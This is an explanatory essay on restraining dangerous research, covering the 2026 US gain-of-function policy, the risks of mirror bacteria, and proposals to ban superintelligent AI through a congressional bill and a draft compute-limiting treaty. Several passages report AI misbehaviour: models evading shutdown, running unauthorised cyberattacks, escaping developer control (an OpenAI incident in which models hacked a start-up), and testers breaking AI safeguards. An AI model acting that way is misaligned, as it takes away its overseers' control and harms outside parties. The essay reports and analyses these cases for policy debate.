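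ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports the same worry among infectious disease specialists. How much the country loses will depend on how the board treats borderline cases. The timetable called for the board to be in place by mid-October and for agencies to publish detailed guidance by mid-November, although another passage gives them until January. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold until it issues its own guidance. It does not seem to have done so by early December.

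### Private and foreign laboratories

Funders enforce a funding rule by threatening to withdraw money, so the rule has little effect on anyone who never received any. The table shows how the 2026 policy applies to different laboratories.

| Who does the work | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| A scientist using a federal grant | No prohibited research, and outside review of borderline projects |
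| A university with federal grants, using private money | A yearly report of such research, but no ban |
| An American company without federal money | Nothing, though officials encourage similar oversight |
| A foreign laboratory without American money | Nothing |

The rule in the second row closes part of an old gap. In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains without first telling NIH, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. It would now have to report such work, but perhaps only after the experiments were over. The government warns companies that ignoring its advice may count against them if they later seek federal money. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. Senator Rand Paul has introduced several bills to create an independent agency to review risky projects, but his plan also concerned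 federally funded research.

New rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed in November 2026, might reach private laboratories through their suppliers. Foreign laboratories are harder to influence. The U.S. government could attach conditions to the NIH grant that Fouchier's team depended on, but it loses that influence if a foreign team loses its American grant and finds another sponsor. The policy also calls for other countries to stop such research, but the only reason it gives them is that the research is dangerous.

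### Molecular handedness

A footnote in the same policy includes "creation of mirror organisms" among the prohibited results. "Mirror" refers to the handedness of molecules. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. The two forms have the same parts in the same order, but turning one around will not make it match the other. One form of carvone, for example, smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because the receptors in the nose also have a handedness.

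Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of many biological molecules, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them. In principle it would work like an ordinary bacterium, provided it could find food it could use.

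A mirror bacterium would be harder for its natural enemies to kill than an ordinary one. Immune cells recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and the enzymes they use to cut up proteins mostly cannot bind to mirror-image proteins. Viruses that infect bacteria have to attach to a surface of the right shape and then use the cell's machinery to multiply, so they probably could not infect a mirror cell. Amoebas and other microbes that eat bacteria might swallow one but fail to digest it.

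### The warning of December 2024

Thirty-eight scientists described these dangers in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in Science accompanied by a 299-page technical report. The scientists included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease. Several had wanted to build a mirror cell. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the article's first author, had received American government funding to work towards one, but dropped the project after studying the risks.

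Scientists reasoned that a mirror bacterium might cause lethal infections because several immune defences would fail at once. People born without some of those defences can die of microbes that rarely harm other people. Mirror bacteria might also cause lethal infections in many animals and plants. They might multiply outside the body too, because some simple nutrients have no handedness. A few existing antibiotics might still work, and drug makers could design others, but nobody could treat all the world's wild animals and plants.

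The scientists estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The Straits Times argues that progress in AI is bringing mirror life closer, so the earlier end of that range should be taken seriously.

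Above all, they recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They opposed even versions with built-in safeguards, because the safeguards might fail or someone might remove them. They wanted funders to refuse to support research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, but they did not want to stop research on mirror molecules. They also invited other scientists to test their reasoning.

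### Conferences and commitments in 2025 and 2026

Biologists discussed the warning in February 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, then at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Most agreed that nobody should make a mirror cell, but they disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, whose advice does not bind governments, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

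In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that mirror cells able to reproduce might spread among people or in the environment, according to InfoCom, which also reports a conference on the subject in Singapore in September. The American funding policy of July is the clearest government restriction so far. Oddly, it lists mirror organisms as a way of "enhancing the harmful consequences" of a biological agent, although a mirror bacterium would be a new organism rather than an enhanced old one. The policy would have been harder to misread if it had mentioned mirror organisms in the main text.

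Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a strategy that RAND published the same month. According to RAND, some people may still try to make mirror life because they reject the warnings, trust their own precautions or want a weapon. RAND recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, including rivals, and be open about its own research, because secrecy would be impractical and would make others suspicious. Leo Szilard chose secrecy in 1939, when he feared one particular enemy. Openness makes more sense here, because a mirror bacterium that spread everywhere would also endanger the country that made it.

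RAND's researchers took the scientists' assessment of the danger as their starting point, so their strategy is not independent evidence that the danger is real. They recommend monitoring, though they say there would be few reliable warning signs. Monitoring might still work before the first cell exists, because building one would require unusual materials and a lot of money. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that after that, the knowledge could spread quickly and containment would be impossible.

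### Could mirror bacteria grow in nature?

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so every claim about one is inferred from ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules. Critics point out that it would be a poor competitor because it could use only part of the food around it. According to InfoCom, British government advisers have said that its reversed shape might also make it worse at infecting cells. Many harmful bacteria need to attach to their host, and the host's molecules would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium.

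Mirror bacteria would spread in the wild only if they multiplied faster than they died. Suppose that an ordinary population grows by 100 percent a day and loses the same amount to viruses, predators and hunger, so its numbers stay level. A mirror population, with less food it could use, might grow by only 20 percent a day. If it lost 10 percent a day because little could attack it, it would double in about a week, until its food ran short. If it lost 30 percent a day, it would die out. These rates are invented, but they illustrate that poor growth alone would not make mirror bacteria safe, and that a lack of predators would not guarantee their success.

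The biochemist Andrew Ellington, a sceptic, compared a ban to forbidding the transistor because of the cybercrime it would allow decades later. His comparison is a better argument against banning the whole field than against banning living mirror cells. People could respond to cybercrime as it appeared, but they might not be able to remove a self-replicating organism from the soil and the sea. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists who think mirror organisms are possible are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

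Scientists can narrow the disagreement without making a mirror cell, for instance by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules and how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. If immune defences coped much better than expected, the case for a ban would be weaker.

### Where to draw the line

Medicine already benefits from mirror molecules. The body's enzymes are slow to break them down and the immune system often ignores them, so a drug made from them can last longer. Etelcalcetide, which treats a hormone disorder in kidney patients on dialysis, consists mostly of right-handed amino acids, the mirror images of the ones that make up human proteins. Hardly anyone proposes banning all mirror molecules. Such a ban would sacrifice drugs like etelcalcetide, which pose no danger of spreading because they cannot reproduce.

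A ban on whole mirror cells would mean giving up much less. Such cells might one day make mirror drugs cheaply, but chemists can already make many of these drugs without them. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the 2024 warning, says in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) that "pretty much everyone" agrees about mirror life. So many people may agree partly because so few would lose anything from a ban.

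The mirror ribosome is the hardest case. Ribosomes are the machines that build proteins in every living cell, and a mirror version could make large mirror proteins that are slow and expensive to produce chemically. It would also be one of the most important missing parts of a mirror cell. Banning mirror ribosomes would keep permitted research further from a living organism, but medicine would lose a useful tool that cannot reproduce by itself. If only the finished cell were banned, a laboratory could lawfully assemble nearly all the parts and would then need only a short time to make the cell.

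A reasonable compromise might be to license work on mirror ribosomes and forbid any attempt to combine mirror-image parts into something that can reproduce. Inspectors could then watch a few known laboratories. This would work only while the equipment stayed rare, and only if someone noticed when a project's purpose changed.

### Restraint before money and careers depend on a field

Berg and his colleagues paused when gene splicing was about two years old and no company depended on it. By 2011 flu researchers had built laboratories and careers around their work, and they used their pause to defend it. When NIH suspended grants in 2025, 40 organisations protested. Work on mirror cells is at an earlier stage than any of this research was. A few laboratories have said they want to build one, but nobody sells a product that needs one, and some of the people best placed to try have decided not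 to.

This is weak evidence that restraint is easier early. Mirror cells are also expected to bring less benefit than flu research, and the feared harm is greater, so scientists might have given them up at any stage. The 2024 signatories also kept their careers, since they can still study mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells. The drawback of acting early, as David Collingridge described, is that nobody yet knows how dangerous the technology would be.

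Still, restraint is likely to become harder. A funder that refuses to pay for a mirror cell today disappoints a handful of researchers. If companies come to rely on mirror ribosomes to make medicines, the same refusal could threaten their investors, employees and patients. A new generation of scientists may also not feel bound by their teachers' promise.

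## Proposals to ban superintelligent AI

Superintelligence, or AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, does not exist as far as anyone knows, so a ban would be preemptive. But unlike mirror bacteria, it is the stated goal of several rich companies, whose investors and employees would lose a great deal if governments banned it. People have been calling for some kind of halt since 2023, first in a short open letter and later in a bill in the US Congress and a draft treaty of 15 articles.

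### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. The institute also called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk.

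No leading developer is known to have paused. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. He may have wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up, though his behaviour also fits his later explanation that he joined a race he could not stop. By July 2026 he was saying that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one.

The letter also gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. A company could have trained a new model and claimed that it was no more powerful, and outsiders could not have checked.

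The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported the idea. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon as a signatory, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories.

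The "prohibition" the statement calls for is a moratorium, and neither of the conditions for ending it is easy to check. The statement does not specify which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus, or which countries' publics have to agree. This vagueness probably helped it win support from people as different as a pioneer of AI research, a prince and a populist, who might not have agreed on the details. But no government could enact the statement as written.

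In 2026 people inside the industry also called for slowing down. Employees of AI companies published a letter in July. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Amodei asked for a slower pace rather than a halt. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, OpenAI has described a similar approach, in which developers would gradually raise limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improved.

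### The bill in Congress

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes them as leading progressives. Sanders explained the bill by saying that someone racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" rather than ease off the accelerator (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

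The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also cover systems that show warning signs, which HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists as evading shutdown commands, making unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction, and repeatedly improving themselves. Read literally, the ban might apply to some existing models, since OpenAI lost control of several in July 2026 and they hacked a start-up.

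The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. That condition would be easier to verify than a scientific consensus. But a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly with weak rules.

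People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve their companies. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

The bill was still in committee when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Its sponsors would have to persuade their more moderate colleagues, then get either Trump's signature or the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override his veto. His Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing of new models before release.

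Some British legislators also want a ban. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported in September that Britain and the United States both had bills against superintelligence. A national law would not bind foreign developers, so the American bill also calls for international agreements.

### Ban, pause or slower pace

These proposals differ in what they would stop and for how long.

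| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement of 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Sanders bill, pause | Work on systems above 10^25 operations | When a new department has staff and safety rules |
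| Sanders bill, ban | Developing superintelligence | Never |
| Amodei's essay | Nothing, but progress would slow | Does not apply |

Suppose companies are four years from superintelligence and researchers need eight years to learn how to control it. A six-month pause would leave the researchers three and a half years short. Halving the pace of AI progress would give them just enough time, provided their own work did not slow down too. A ban that lasted until they finished would give them enough time even if they needed 20 years. But if they had overestimated the danger, the ban would do the most harm, because it would withhold useful technology the longest.

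### A treaty that counts operations and chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, perhaps decades.

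They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it. The draft therefore limits things that inspectors can count. The first is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a computer performs during training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
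- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, released in 2024, so the treaty would forbid another training run of that size. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

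The draft would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be at a site open to inspectors within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

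Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

Counting chips partly avoids the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, which is that the purpose of military AI is hidden in software. But inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so one method is to connect them with cables too slow for large-scale training. This may work less well in future, because newer models learn partly by producing and grading many answers, which looks much like ordinary use.

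### What 16 chips can do

The limits on chips and training are meant to work together. The time a training run takes is

*operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used)*

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running at 50 percent of capacity perform 8 × 10^15, which adds up to 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 400 years. Scher and colleagues estimate one week for 10^22 and two years for 10^24, because they assume that the chips use less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. On either estimate, someone who stayed within the chip limit would have to run the chips continuously for years to exceed the training limit.

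About 260 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $8 million at 2025 prices, could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in three months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think a site with fewer than 100 might be very hard to find. A determined government could therefore probably hide a run slightly above the limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to hide, because it would need about 6,300 chips for a year. Setting the limit low leaves a margin between the smallest violation and a run that might be dangerous.

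### Why the draft restricts research

That margin would shrink as researchers found better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^24, a hundredth as much, after about 4.2 years. If methods improved sixfold a year, the same drop would take 2.6 years.

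The same progress would eventually make the chip limit useless. Sixteen chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year. If the operations needed for a given result fell threefold each year, then in about five and a half years sixteen chips could do in a year what takes 10^26 operations today. If they fell sixfold, this would take little more than three years. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

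The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across computers in different locations, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. A new international office would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not let anyone fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative, because AI improves through both larger computers and better methods.

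This is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations, while countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic skills in the field. Unlike building a mirror cell, which requires a laboratory, thinking of a better algorithm may require only a notebook. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

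AI models could also do forbidden research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models could contribute little to creating superintelligence, so people could safely keep running them. They warned that inspections would have to be more intrusive once models could contribute more. Some of Anthropic's engineers already let a model write their code, so models may reach that point soon.

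### Inspections and penalties

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body. That body would propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto a proposed change. The treaty would last indefinitely. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently.

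Each country would punish its own violators. The Council could demand closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions if it found that a country had broken the treaty. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The other parties would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression.

The draft treaty would allow force even against countries that had never joined it. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under the UN Charter, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Many international lawyers would disagree, because they accept self-defence only against an attack that has begun or is imminent. Governments might act anyway if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but a treaty the target never joined would not make the attack lawful.

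A more basic flaw in the inspection rules is that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the Council first approved the request by consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no single country can block an inspection. The Council would also need consensus to declare a violation. Enforcement against either country would therefore depend on spies and the threat of force, as it would have under the Baruch Plan.

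### Would governments agree?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They think it would emerge if leaders understood the danger, and they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and a register of chips. They cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, but armies did not value those weapons much, whereas many officials and executives expect superintelligence to be the most valuable technology in history.

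One country would gain little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the two countries might gain a couple of years. This is why Amodei and Demis Hassabis would slow down only if others did. But it also means that a treaty would need only the United States and China to start.

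The leader in a race has the most to lose from a freeze. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A freeze would suit China better while it was behind, although China would also give up its chance of overtaking the U.S.

### The benefits lost

The draft treaty would let people keep today's AI services, and Scher and colleagues encourage research on AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery. They accept that the world would give up some benefits of more general AI, and that the treaty would be expensive for industry and financial markets. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies these sacrifices.

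Whether a halt would save more lives than it lost depends heavily on the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent five million deaths a year, so that a 20-year halt would lose 100 million lives. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, so the halt would be worthwhile if it removed more than an eighth of the risk. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and even a halt that removed all the risk would lose more lives than it saved. People who also value future generations would still favour the halt.

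Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10 percent. But researchers have no special skill at forecasting humanity's future, and the survey is three years old.

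### Authoritarian misuse

A government that tracks chips and interviews scientists could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the race to build superintelligence is more dangerous to freedom. If one company succeeded and could control the result, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared international control.

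The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the new controls for nothing. The draft is more modest than Bostrom's freedom tags because it would monitor a few industries and professions rather than everybody.

A neglected danger is that the draft lets the United States and China agree on amendments that bind every other party without its consent. A country that objected could leave, but only by surrendering its large chip clusters, and it might later face an attack if others suspected it of building superintelligence. Countries such as France or India would probably insist on seats on the Council, which the draft allows, but each new member would have a veto and would slow decisions.

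### Secret projects

A secret project would most likely be in a military or intelligence facility, where governments least want foreign inspectors. The draft allows lighter inspections there because no great power would sign otherwise. This is the trade-off between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. Scher and colleagues admit that spies might not get into military sites, and hope that frightened insiders would report violations.

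Scher and colleagues also don't require countries to destroy their chips, which makes it easier to break the treaty openly. A country could expel the inspectors and start training the same day, whereas if everyone had destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose the milder rule to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They mention other safeguards for nervous parties, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

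A treaty banning superintelligence could still be useful if it failed to detect some projects. A secret team would have few chips, could not recruit or publish openly, and could be exposed by any member, so it would probably progress much more slowly than today's companies. The delay would not provide permanent safety, especially if the team's methods kept improving.

### AI as a normal technology

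Other critics reject the comparison with a doomsday weapon. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, inventions affect society only as businesses and public bodies learn to use them, which takes decades and leaves time to correct mistakes. They argue that governments should regulate AI where people use it, such as in hospitals and banks, and strengthen defences against misuse. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these are hard to enforce and make society depend on a small number of companies.

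Scher and colleagues agree that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, and that better defences are worth building. But they doubt defences would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the new tools first.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone chose to rely on it. Slow adoption protects patients from an unreliable diagnostic program, because a hospital can refuse to use it, but would not protect anyone from a system that escaped its developer's control and acted by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this with ordinary security measures and limits on what AI is allowed to do. OpenAI's hacking incident is some evidence against relying on such measures,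 but it did not threaten humanity, so it falls well short of showing that only a ban would work.

### How a halt should end

A government is more likely to accept a halt if it knows how the halt could end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier agreements on arms and the environment and found none that defines what its parties must achieve before they can stop complying. The agreements mostly explain how a dissatisfied party can withdraw. Finke assumes a limit on computing power like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which governments could raise in steps, and rates several ways to decide when to raise it.

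| Reason to relax the limit | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries have set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Preparations for advanced AI have succeeded | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

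Every condition for relaxing a treaty's limits has drawbacks. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. A record without incidents might only mean that the limits were working, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident deliberately. The success of preparations is the most relevant condition but is hard to define. Finke describes a study in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no single tester broke through in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke through in all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

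Finke recommends that a new organisation spend the first five years working out the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the shortest time taken so far to build a large AI data centre, so that the parties could respond if an outsider started building one.

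Under this plan, a government that wanted to resume the race would only have to block agreement and wait. Companies might also spend the fifth year preparing to restart, as Finke acknowledges. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would instead continue until its leading members agree to relax it, so a single government could prolong it long after the danger had passed. Their rule is safer if delay is much less harmful than extinction, but governments are more likely to sign Finke's.

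### Making restraint credible

Rivals may still fear what a country would do if it got far ahead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, since a rival that feared this might start a war to stop it from getting such AI. They assume that the United States might build the technology, so their proposals are an alternative to a ban, but a ban also depends on promises that rivals can believe.

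They describe two obstacles. A penalty that looks severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. And a country's intentions can change, because voters replace its leaders and power may corrupt them.

Some ways of showing good faith therefore work badly. If dominating its rivals were worth 100 to an aggressive government, it would gladly spend 30 to convince them that it was peaceful, avoid a war and dominate them later. A deposit that it lost only if it broke its promise would work better, but would have to be worth more than 100. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A very powerful government might take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its rival at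 the same time.

A rival may not need complete reassurance to refrain from going to war. Suppose it would go to war if it saw more than a 15 percent chance of being crushed. It thinks the United States has a 50 percent chance of gaining overwhelming power and would then have a 40 percent chance of abusing that power, so it puts the danger at 20 percent. If diplomacy, stronger congressional control over war and a deposit of chips reduced the 40 percent to 25 percent, the danger would fall to 12.5 percent and the rival would not go to war. Patell and Guest think such measures might work together even if none would be enough alone, though they call the deposit speculative and far outside normal policy.

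A treaty against superintelligence would make some of this easier, because no country would gain overwhelming power from AI if the treaty held. But a country that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish. The chips it had deposited abroad would then be a poor deterrent, so the deposit would have to be large enough to keep it from finishing the project. If rivals held most of a country's chips, it could not train a superintelligence without their consent. No great power has offered to accept such an arrangement.
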